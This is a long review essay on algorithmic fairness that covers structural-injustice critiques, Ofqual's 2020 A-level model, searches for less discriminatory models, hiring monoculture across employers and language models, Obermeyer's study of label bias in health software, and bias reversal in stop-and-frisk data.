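Fairness tests usually record race as one entry among many in a person's data. Under one such test, counterfactual fairness, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person been of another race. A researcher might also draw a causal diagram with arrows from race to neighbourhood, schooling and arrests, as if race existed apart from them and caused them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that nobody can change a person's race in isolation, which counts against both the test and the diagram. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the field treats attributes such as race as "fixed"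 when they are "structural, institutional, and relational."

On this view, researchers should spend less effort estimating the effect of race in general and more studying the practices that give race its consequences. In Mayson's New Orleans example, a researcher has to know how the police choose whom to arrest to know what a man's arrest indicates about him.

But the objection doesn't apply to every question about race. A researcher can send an employer two identical applications under names common among different racial groups and compare the responses. This changes only a name rather than a person's whole history, and it measures how the employer reacts to a sign of race. Crude racial categories are also needed to find disparities, such as New Orleans police arresting Black residents more often.

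### Injustice beyond the loan decision

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that most fairness measures concern distribution, meaning who gets loans or who suffers errors. The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought a focus on distribution leaves out structural injustice, which can continue even when most people involved follow accepted rules.

Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's arrival has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she can't afford anywhere else. Under public pressure, the company helps provide low-interest loans through an algorithm that meets a respected standard of fairness. Mandy gets the largest loan available. The company boasts that it has put social justice into practice, but Mandy will probably sink into debt because her wages and the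 city's rents haven't changed.

Kasirzadeh wants researchers to consider power and social dynamics, and to adopt Young's idea of forward-looking responsibility. Young held that people who take part in an unjust process share a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame. For the company in the example, that would presumably mean doing something about housing as well as lending.

The example somewhat favors the argument, because the loan is bad for Mandy whatever fairness standard the algorithm meets. An ordinary check on whether she could repay it might have revealed this. When an algorithm distributes something valuable, such as a scarce medical treatment, a fair share helps people even if their society remains unjust. Kasirzadeh agrees that distribution matters and objects only to ignoring everything else. A more practical difficulty is that "power relations" is too vague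 for an engineer to measure.

### Measuring places as well as people

Tang, London and colleagues (2025), including Kasirzadeh, want researchers to measure structural injustice by studying social determinants as well as race and sex. They make this case in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A social determinant describes a place or institution, not an individual, and varies largely because of social forces such as funding and policy. If it is an average over an area's residents, the area's boundaries must not depend on their characteristics.

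Tang and colleagues count school funding per pupil in a ZIP code as a social determinant, but not the ZIP code itself, because only the schools can be improved. They treat the racial make-up of an old redlined district as a proxy for race because officials drew the district's boundaries according to race.

Such information is often missing from the field's data. The Adult dataset, a standard test for fairness methods, contains no addresses. Tang and colleagues show what this can hide with census data from California, where the median income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. A fairness test that compared Black women with everyone else would put both groups together. (The index of deprivation is itself partly based on income, so some relationship was inevitable.)

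Tang and colleagues' medical example is more informative. In the records of OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system, the median age at first breast cancer screening differed by nearly five years between white women in rich and poor areas, although the same guideline applied to all of them. They simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor area, and when they gave women there the screening ages typical of the rich area, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461 (about 7%). They warn that the simulation does not show what causes the delays. Anyone planning a programme to bring screening forward would first have to find out whether transport, cost or something else was holding women back.

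Tang and colleagues also use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that remedies based only on race can create new injustices. In the model, applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, and minority applicants are more common in the poor region. Applicants from the rich region score higher, but within each region, race makes no difference to applicants' preparation.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and a college reserves 30 of its 100 places for them. It will admit 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of the others. If it applies these rates in both regions, a majority applicant from the poor region must be in the top 8.75% there, while a minority applicant from the rich region need only be in the top 15%. If scores in the two regions are similar, the student from the poor region needs the higher score. If scores in the poor region are much lower,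 that student may need the lower score.

Tang and colleagues therefore describe a paradox in which the quota becomes more likely to cause this harm as the regions become more equal. But the paradox depends on how the college fills its places. If the college sets one minimum score for each racial group across both regions, majority applicants from the poor region always face the higher minimum, however far behind their region is. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out racial discrimination inside schools. Such discrimination would strengthen the case for considering race.

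Tang and colleagues say they want to find conditions that someone can change, not just add neighbourhood deprivation to the attributes in existing tests. They ask researchers to make neighbourhood data available in forms that protect privacy, to build causal models in which policies can act on those conditions, and to compare outcomes across levels of deprivation. The last proposal, which they call Social Determinant Parity, is still a measure of distance from equality, so Fazelpour and Lipton's objection applies to it too. It can show that women in poor areas have later screenings, but not why they do or who should act.

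### Formal and substantive fairness

Even accurate measurements do not settle what makes a decision fair. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, discuss COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool whose scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. They argue that courts perpetuate past discrimination if they use even accurate scores to imprison people whose risk comes from segregation, police brutality and underfunded services. Ben Green later described this as a contrast between formal fairness, which concerns how a decision treats people given the information available, and substantive fairness, which also concerns the inequality behind that information and whether the decision deepens it.

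The contrast goes further than Hellman's objection to compounding injustice because it also covers a tool's purpose. Sentencing has several aims, including rehabilitation, deterrence, just punishment and preventing further crimes by the offender. Researchers have data suited to machine learning only for the last of these. Green and Hu worry that a risk score will therefore lead judges to give that aim more weight, which would change sentencing policy without public debate.

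Green and Hu also warn that a model trained on old records will keep overstating the risk for Black defendants if reforms reduce reoffending in their communities. This problem is at least partly technical, because newer data would help, and Green and Hu mention research on models that adjust when outcome rates change.

Under a substantive standard, a designer would have to ask what a tool is for and how its decisions affect existing inequality before choosing a measure of fairness. The obvious objection is that people disagree deeply about what a just society looks like, whereas a regulator can check whether a company has passed a formal test, even if that test is narrow. Green and Hu accept the disagreement and want democratic deliberation to settle such questions alongside technical analysis. That is more legitimate than leaving them to engineers, but it does not guarantee substantive fairness,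 since elected legislatures passed the mandatory minimum sentences that many structural critics want to abolish.

### Whether to build the system at all

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that work on bias draws attention away from whether a system should exist. Face recognition that worked equally well on everyone, for example, would be fairer in one sense but also a better tool for surveillance. Selbst and colleagues trace the problem to method, arguing that someone who starts with a model and gradually adds more of the social setting never reaches the point of asking whether the model was a good idea.

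This diversion can suit the companies involved. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critical works, recounts a historical parallel from the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame. When civil rights and feminist activists challenged US insurers for setting premiums by risk group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter. The debate then shifted from whether insurers should sort people this way at all to whether the predictions were accurate.

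Under this view, researchers would study the existing institution before proposing a tool for it, and would consider not building one. Selbst and colleagues think people should strongly resist a new technology when its setting is too complex to model properly.

Mayson's defence of risk scores is the best reply. Declining to use a tool leaves some other way of deciding in place, and in a courtroom that is usually a judge's own prediction. So the case for refusal is weak if a judge will make the same forecast less carefully, and much stronger if nobody needs to make it. A city without face recognition, for example, can identify fewer people. Mayson also thinks some forecasts should stop, and praises Pennsylvania's sentencing commission for concluding that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

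Work on bias can also help opponents of a system. Activists campaigning against Pennsylvania's sentencing tool argued that the tool was rooted in the racial disparities of the state's criminal justice system. Evidence of disparities can support such arguments even when the people who collected it only hoped to improve the tool.

### What the structural view recommends

The most direct remedy is to reform the institution that produces the disparity, which can be done without changing a model. Mayson suggests hearing criminal cases sooner, so that defendants have less time to miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. Weinberg reports that Ochigame and colleagues propose ending money bail and mandatory minimum sentences, and that they think a focus on fair algorithms tends to push these reforms aside.

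Governments could also redistribute money and services to places where risk is high. Mayson cites an estimate by Patrick Sharkey and colleagues that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents reduce a city's murder rate by 9% and its violent crime rate by 6%. If that is even roughly right, policy can change the risk that risk scores measure.

Predictions could help direct these efforts. Mayson would use models to diagnose institutions as well as assess individuals. For example, if past arrests are worse predictors for Black defendants than for white ones, that suggests police have been arresting Black people with too little cause, and gives the city a reason to change its policing.

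Most of these remedies depend on legislatures and public agencies and would take years. Meanwhile, a bank still has to approve or refuse each application. The structural view gives it less guidance on those decisions, beyond the questions of whether a loan will leave the borrower better off and whether the bank should use a score at all.

Supporters of the view also disagree about how much priority automated systems deserve. Mayson fears that campaigns against algorithms will distract people from the predictions judges have always made. Selbst and colleagues think that when the stakes are high, people should study a tool's possible effects before introducing it. In practice, this would be a special precaution for new technology, even though they attribute much of the injustice to the institutions around it.

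## The view that machine discrimination is a risk of its own

People who hold the distinct-risk view can accept that records often describe an unequal world correctly, and that unjust institutions made it unequal. They argue that automation adds to the problem because designers make choices that create or enlarge disparities the data did not require. They also argue that the risk deserves priority because one system can repeat the same judgement across a whole job market, it can sort people into groups that no law protects, and the people it affects often can't find out why it decided as it did.

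### Design as a source of disparity

Stinson argues that an algorithm itself can be biased even when the data are sound. Alphabetical order worked this way in the Toronto schools, and some standard machine-learning methods can too. One of them, k-means, divides data into a chosen number of clusters and places a centre in each to minimise the total distance from the data points to their centres. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one, a program with two centres may put both in the large group. Similarly, a health service that placed two clinics to minimise total travel might put both in the city and none in a remote village, even with an accurate map. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues, who changed what the program minimises and got one centre for each group from the same data.

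The UK's 2020 A-level results are Stinson's best-known case. A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England, and they were cancelled that year because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted grades instead. Because teachers' grades are usually a little high, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a model to bring them into line with earlier years. The model tied pupils' grades closely to their school's past results. Nobody could get an A*, the top grade, at a school that had never had one, and if 5% of a school's pupils usually failed, the bottom 5% failed in 2020 too.

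Stinson finds no fault with the training data, which included every school's exam history, and thinks it was reasonable to use that history to adjust a school's grades. The mistake was to apply it to individuals in such detail. Another rule favoured private schools. An LSE article (2020) explains that the model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject. The share of A* and A grades at fee-paying schools rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than twice the rise at state comprehensives. The difference in class sizes was real, but it was not evidence that pupils in small classes deserved better grades. Axios (2020) reported that the government dropped the results and accepted the teachers' grades after days of front-page controversy.

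### Equally accurate models with different disparities

The A-level model was a poor one, so its faults might be weak evidence about good models. Model multiplicity extends the argument to good models. It means that many models can be equally accurate on the same task and still make different predictions about particular people. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay.

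| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 30 | 50 |
| Men approved | 70 | 50 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected | 20 women | 10 women, 10 men |
| Applicants wrongly approved | 20 men | 10 women, 10 men |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The lender makes the same number of each kind of mistake with either model, but only Model A produces a disparity. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model has a disparity, an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity almost always exists. Engineers already try many inputs and settings, but they will find the fairer version only by luck unless they compare disparities as well as accuracy.

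US law already has a use for such a model. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows that a practice produces a disparity, and the defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a "less discriminatory alternative" would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. Because companies have the data and the engineers, Black and colleagues think a company should have to show that it made a reasonable search for such an alternative before it calls its model necessary.

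Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, agreed to let an independent monitor carry out such a search. The monitor found that the company's model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then tried other combinations of inputs and settings and found several models with smaller disparities, whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, objecting that the alternative would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The two sides could not agree on how close in performance two models must be to count as equally good. The work took most of two years even with the company's cooperation, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

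### How much a search can achieve

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those applicants. To approve equal numbers with as few mistakes as possible, the lender could turn down 20 people in the first group who would have repaid. That is 20 errors in 200 decisions, or 90% accuracy. So in this example the two goals conflict only above 90% accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, another model could, in principle, be just as accurate and approve both groups at the same rate.

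The lender may never find that rival, because the calculation requires knowing who will repay. So Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search on real data. They trained up to 100 versions of a model, changing only the random sample of records or the random starting point, and kept the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on data they had set aside. On the Adult census dataset, the chosen version's gap on fresh data was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average version's. Random forest models also got slightly better at their task, while logistic regression models got worse. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no statistically significant reduction.

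These figures support a good objection to the argument from design. If a search removes only a few percentage points from a much larger disparity, most of the disparity must come from something other than an arbitrary choice between models. Researchers disagree about how much more a better search would remove. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) concludes that deliberately looking for fairer models among equally accurate ones is well worth the effort, while *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) warns that the hoped-for benefits may not appear in practice. Designers also make larger choices that these searches don't test, such as which label to predict.

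Companies also complain that a search could go on forever, since another attempt might always find a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a procedure companies can use to show they have searched enough. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. They also prove that a company with full information could get very close.

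Courts have the opposite problem, because it is too easy to invent an alternative afterwards. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the old records and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity among the later applicants, but it would be useless to a bank. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new applicants. They also advise against punishing a company for rejecting a model that later turned out fairer. On the German data, their own search picked the version that proved fairest less than 2% of the time.

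Another objection is that these problems can arise without a machine, since a clerk with a filing cabinet could have made Toronto's mistake. But an employer can't retrain a manager a hundred times and keep the fairest version, while a software company can do something very similar with a model at modest cost. That is a reason to expect more of the company, even if the choice of model explains only part of the disparity.

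### One system used by many employers

A prejudiced manager can turn someone away from one firm. In an experiment with 83,000 fictitious job applications, Patrick Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between large US employers, so an applicant whom one firm rejected unfairly might do better at the next. If both firms screen applicants with the same software, both may unfairly reject the same person.

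Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their 2021 result that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use their own, less accurate method. Independent judgements bring more information to the market, and one firm can spot a good candidate another has missed. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are more concerned about the applicants. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes their argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

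Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same 20 employers, and each employer interviews a quarter of them. If all 20 use the same ranking, they interview the same 250 people and the other 750 get no interview. If the employers judge independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, which is roughly three people out of the 1,000.

Employers may not need to share a whole system for this to happen. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that shared components would be enough to make outcomes more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by having 20 language models from five companies rate real résumés. In one simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed a quarter of the applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, which would be 200 people in the example.

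Some of that agreement is reasonable, since a poor candidate ought to fail at most firms. But the models also shared mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. An employer's decisions may therefore differ less than expected from a competitor's, even if the two use different suppliers.

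*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same effect among real applicants. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model for each position then recommended them or didn't. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent, the expected share at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would be only about 3%. A more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, also showed more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce, an excess that did not appear in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

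Bommasani and colleagues could not measure whether the people rejected everywhere they applied would have done the jobs well. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, applicants would have had to try about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

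### Whether uniform rejection costs anyone a job

The best objection is that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left without a job whether or not the firms use the same ranking. If nobody knows anything about the rankings in advance, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either way. A firm whose favourite has already taken another job will hire the runner-up, so rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all.

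They make a similar point about social groups. A single shared algorithm is more dangerous than many different ones if algorithms are likely to rank every member of some group last. If no algorithm is that biased, many separate ones could still exclude an entire group by accident, which a shared one can't do. Kim and colleagues' simulations also support part of the objection. With a fixed number of jobs, successful applicants ended up with employers they liked better when firms shared a model, because those applicants had more offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a match about seven times as likely when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

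Hedden and Raghavan are right that the number of rejections does not show how many people are left unemployed. But the objection is weaker for loans, because a bank that refuses one customer does not have to lend to another. It also leaves open who misses out. Even if the same number of people miss out, a bias that many models share can shift the burden onto one group.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found signs of this in ten language models. The researchers compared each base model, which has learned to predict text, with the same model after post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and do tasks well. The models chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest race, sex and age, and counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the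 ten models chose him or her less than half the time.

Exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about matters other than race, sex and age, probably because the post-trained models paid more attention to skills and experience. But the models excluded 20.1% of candidates when their graduation dates made them look older, and 14.5% of the same candidates when the dates made them look younger. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates during post-training.

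The models generally favoured Black and female candidates, so they were not simply reproducing the prejudices that earlier experiments had found among employers. But the models were fairly small and were given short profiles instead of full résumés, so the systems employers use might behave differently.

### Groups that no law protects

A system may repeatedly reject people who share no trait that discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter points out that algorithms can sort people into groups such as dog owners or video gamers, or by patterns in their online behaviour that have no everyday name. The law helps these groups only if they happen to overlap with a protected one. Wachter argues that these groups deserve protection because belonging to one can work like a trait a person can't change, since people who don't know they are in a group can't leave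 it.

The pymetrics games come close to this. The company trained each model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played, and it reused an applicant's results for 330 days. An applicant who played differently from the employees could therefore belong to a disadvantaged group for most of a year without knowing the group existed. Bommasani and colleagues note that some people who are rejected everywhere will share no trait that US agencies have the authority to investigate.

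One objection is that every selection rule creates groups. An employer who wants fast typists disadvantages slow ones, but few people think civil rights law should protect slow typists. The law singles out race and sex because of a long history of mistreatment that affects many parts of people's lives. A lender's rule against dog owners seems arbitrary, but dog owners have no such history, so "discrimination" is a strange word for it.

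If a single lender had such a rule, it would not matter much, because dog owners could borrow elsewhere. If every lender bought the same model, dog owners would have nowhere else to go. The argument for protecting unrecognised groups is therefore much stronger where decisions are uniform, and there it doesn't depend on calling the treatment discrimination. *Allocation Multiplicity* describes a suitable remedy, proposed by Creel and Hellman, in which decision-makers choose at random among equally good models. Different people would then lose out at different firms, and nobody would need to identify the group first.

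### Reasons hidden from the people affected

According to Axios, the A-level grades seemed to students to come from an unexplained black box. LSE adds that there was no clear appeals procedure when the results came out, and that the one available was complicated and cost money. But the students knew that a model had changed their grades and could compare results on the same day, whereas job applicants usually receive their rejections separately and without reasons.

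Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. After employer after employer turned him down, Behm learned that they were all using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. Disability is a protected trait, but someone in Behm's position can't bring a claim without first discovering what happened. Even then, they may have to prove a great deal. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) examines how a claimant with little money and little information about a model could prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

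Critics of the opacity argument reply that human minds are harder to inspect than software. A manager may not know why one applicant impressed them more than another, and nobody can repeat the interview with only the applicant's face changed. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking rather than from many separate decisions. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same applicants through hundreds of models, a test that would have been impossible with human recruiters.

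That reply works well for researchers and regulators, but less well for applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could run their test because pymetrics agreed to share its data and models, which few such companies do. A rejected applicant may still learn nothing from software that an investigator could examine thoroughly. The opacity depends mostly on who has access, so law can reduce it. The opacity argument is therefore a better case for disclosure than for avoiding algorithms.

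### Safeguards for automated decisions

Supporters of this view want to place duties on developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions. These might be a general duty of care, as in the law Colorado passed in 2024, or more specific tasks. Black and colleagues say that a company should collect or estimate the demographic information needed to measure disparities, test its model before and after putting it into use, search for less discriminatory versions, and have a process for adopting them. It should also record why it stopped searching. They would expect a company to spend more when the disparity is larger, and would not accept the money already spent on a model as an excuse for keeping it. They add that finding a less discriminatory version does not justify a system that nobody should use at all.

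Outside audits can check this work, but their results depend on what they count. US regulators commonly look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.9, which is above that threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11% of those they could test fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling the figures had hidden this, just as a system that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could look equal overall. Bommasani and colleagues want audits to cover each position, and agencies to monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor. Bone and colleagues want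 regulators to compare biases across firms, since no single employer can see that its competitors are rejecting the same people.

Finally, people need a way to contest a decision. To be useful, it would have to give them the main reasons for the result and access to someone who can change it, without the fees and complications that A-level students faced. Where many employers rely on one vendor, appealing to a single employer may not be enough. If an applicant's stored game results were wrong, the vendor would have to correct them, or the next employer would receive the same recommendation.

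## Whether disparities come from the data or from the system

A disparity in a system's decisions can come from the world the records describe, the choice of people the records cover, the label, the training, or the rule that turns scores into decisions. Comparing the system's output with its training data rarely shows which is responsible. To find out, researchers have to change one and hold the rest constant, or find a separate measure of what the label is supposed to represent. Companies seldom give outsiders the access this requires, so good studies are scarce.

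### A label that stood in for illness

US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management," which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of an academic hospital. They also had the patients' bills, diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare each score with how ill the person was.

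The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Yet the software did not use race, and its predictions of spending were well calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Spending is a poor proxy for illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in medicine and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

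The researchers tested how much the label mattered by training three new models with the same method on the same patients' records, changing only what each model predicted.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
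| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

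Supporters of the reflection view can point out that the spending records were correct and that unequal access to care began outside the software. But the company chose to predict spending, and a different choice would have removed most of the disparity. Both causes were necessary, since predicting cost would have done little harm if equally ill people had cost the same to treat. So it makes no sense to divide this disparity into a percentage from society and a percentage from the design.

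Comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed the problem, because the software already selected Black patients more often than white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected. The researchers could tell that this was too few only because they had a measure of illness. When they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill, the Black share of patients selected rose to 46.5%.

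### When more information makes a prediction worse

Developers often give a model every variable they have, assuming that useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra variables can make predictions worse when the label is only a proxy for the outcome of interest. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. It takes fewer offences to get the same arrest record there, so that person has probably offended less. If the district itself has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably offend less in future too, but the police there are more likely to make another arrest. Including the district therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

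Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is that a developer should leave out a variable if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it goes with a higher value of the label but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the variable has a linear effect on the prediction. Using the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, so when they tested it on 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate who would offend again. Whether including the district made the predictions better or worse depended on what they assumed in the simulation.

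Their medical test is more convincing because illness is recorded separately from cost. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, they trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only 128 inputs about current health. Whatever the number of places in the care programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients. Both models used the same faulty label, so a developer's choice of inputs can increase or reduce the damage from a bad label.

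### How a biased officer's records can favour the people he targeted

Mayson's title, *Bias In, Bias Out*, is also a common summary of how models pick up prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, show that a model trained on a prejudiced person's records can instead favour the people he was prejudiced against. Their argument depends on selective labels, which are outcomes known only if someone makes a particular decision. For example, a bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and the police learn who is carrying contraband only among the people they search.

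Suppose a police database lists the same ages, streets and times of day for 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians. In each group, 20 people are acting nervously, and half of them are carrying contraband. Of the 80 who are calm, 5% are carrying it, so 14 people in each group have contraband. The officer can see who is nervous but does not record it.

1. The officer searches white pedestrians only if they seem nervous. He searches 20 and finds contraband on 10.
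2. He is prejudiced against Black pedestrians and searches all 100 of them. He finds contraband on 14.
3. The database now shows that 50% of searches of white pedestrians succeeded, compared with 14% of searches of Black pedestrians.
4. A model trained on those searches, with race as an input, predicts a 50% risk for every white pedestrian and a 14% risk for every Black one.
5. If the police then search anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, they will search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones.

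Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The prediction for Black pedestrians is correct because the officer searched all of them. The prediction for white pedestrians is much too high because the officer searched only the nervous ones. As an officer's prejudice against a group grows, he searches more of its members who give him little reason for suspicion, and the model's estimate for that group falls.

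The same can happen in hiring, although prejudice there produces fewer records rather than more. A manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants may hire only the outstanding ones. Those employees then perform very well, and a model trained on employees' performance will predict better performance from Black applicants in general.

Bias reversal depends on what the developer asks the model to predict. Three models trained on the same officer's work would give very different results:

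| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people he searched | 50% | 14% |
| Whether he would search the person | 20% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting everyone he did not search as carrying none | 10% | 14% |
| True share carrying contraband | 14% | 14% |

The second model copies the officer's prejudice. Developers of hiring software commonly train it this way, on employers' past decisions, according to several papers that Rambachan and Roth cite. Pymetrics did something similar when it trained models to tell a company's current employees from other people. The third model also makes Black pedestrians look riskier, because the officer missed four white people with contraband and the database counts them as innocent. The risk scores that courts use resemble the third model, because they usually count people who reoffend without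 getting caught as not having reoffended.

Reversal can fail for other reasons. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the labels are false. If the database contains everything the officer can see, his choice of whom to search does not distort the success rates for otherwise identical people, so no reversal occurs. Leaving race out of the inputs can also change the result, or even its direction, unless other variables reveal a person's race. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the officer simply sets a lower bar for searching Black people. They warn that stereotypes, or less reliable judgements about one group, might have different effects.

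The researchers tested the theory on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. They then deleted some of the searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice, so that between 80% and 95% of the remaining searches were of Black people. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model that predicted contraband among people searched ranked fewer Black people in the riskier half, while each of the other two methods ranked more. The results match the theory, but the researchers simulated the prejudice and assumed the contraband records were accurate.

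LeCun remarked that systems are biased when data is biased, but knowing only that an officer was prejudiced is not enough to predict which group a model trained on his records will disadvantage.

### Equal data and unequal errors

A model sometimes does worse for one group even when its training data contain equal numbers from each. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) investigates one possible reason. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. If the patterns in one group are simpler, training a network on both groups may improve its performance on that group and reduce it on the other.

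To measure how much training on two groups together widens the accuracy gap between them, Bell and Sagun first trained a separate network on each group and recorded the difference in accuracy. Then they trained one network on both groups and recorded the difference again. They call the second gap divided by the first the amplification factor. For example, if the separate networks are right 90% and 80% of the time and the combined one is right 88% and 76% of the time, the gap has grown from 10 points to 12 and the factor is 1.2.

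The first tests used pictures that had nothing to do with social groups. In one, the easy "group" required a network to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard one, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Over many such pairs, the gap between the groups changed by a factor of 1.19 with ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, and 0.84 with LeNet, a much simpler one. The choice of network therefore determined whether the gap grew or shrank. However, the simpler networks were inaccurate on everything, which may be why their gaps were small. Stopping ResNet-18's training early made the factor larger, and making the network wider brought it close to 1.

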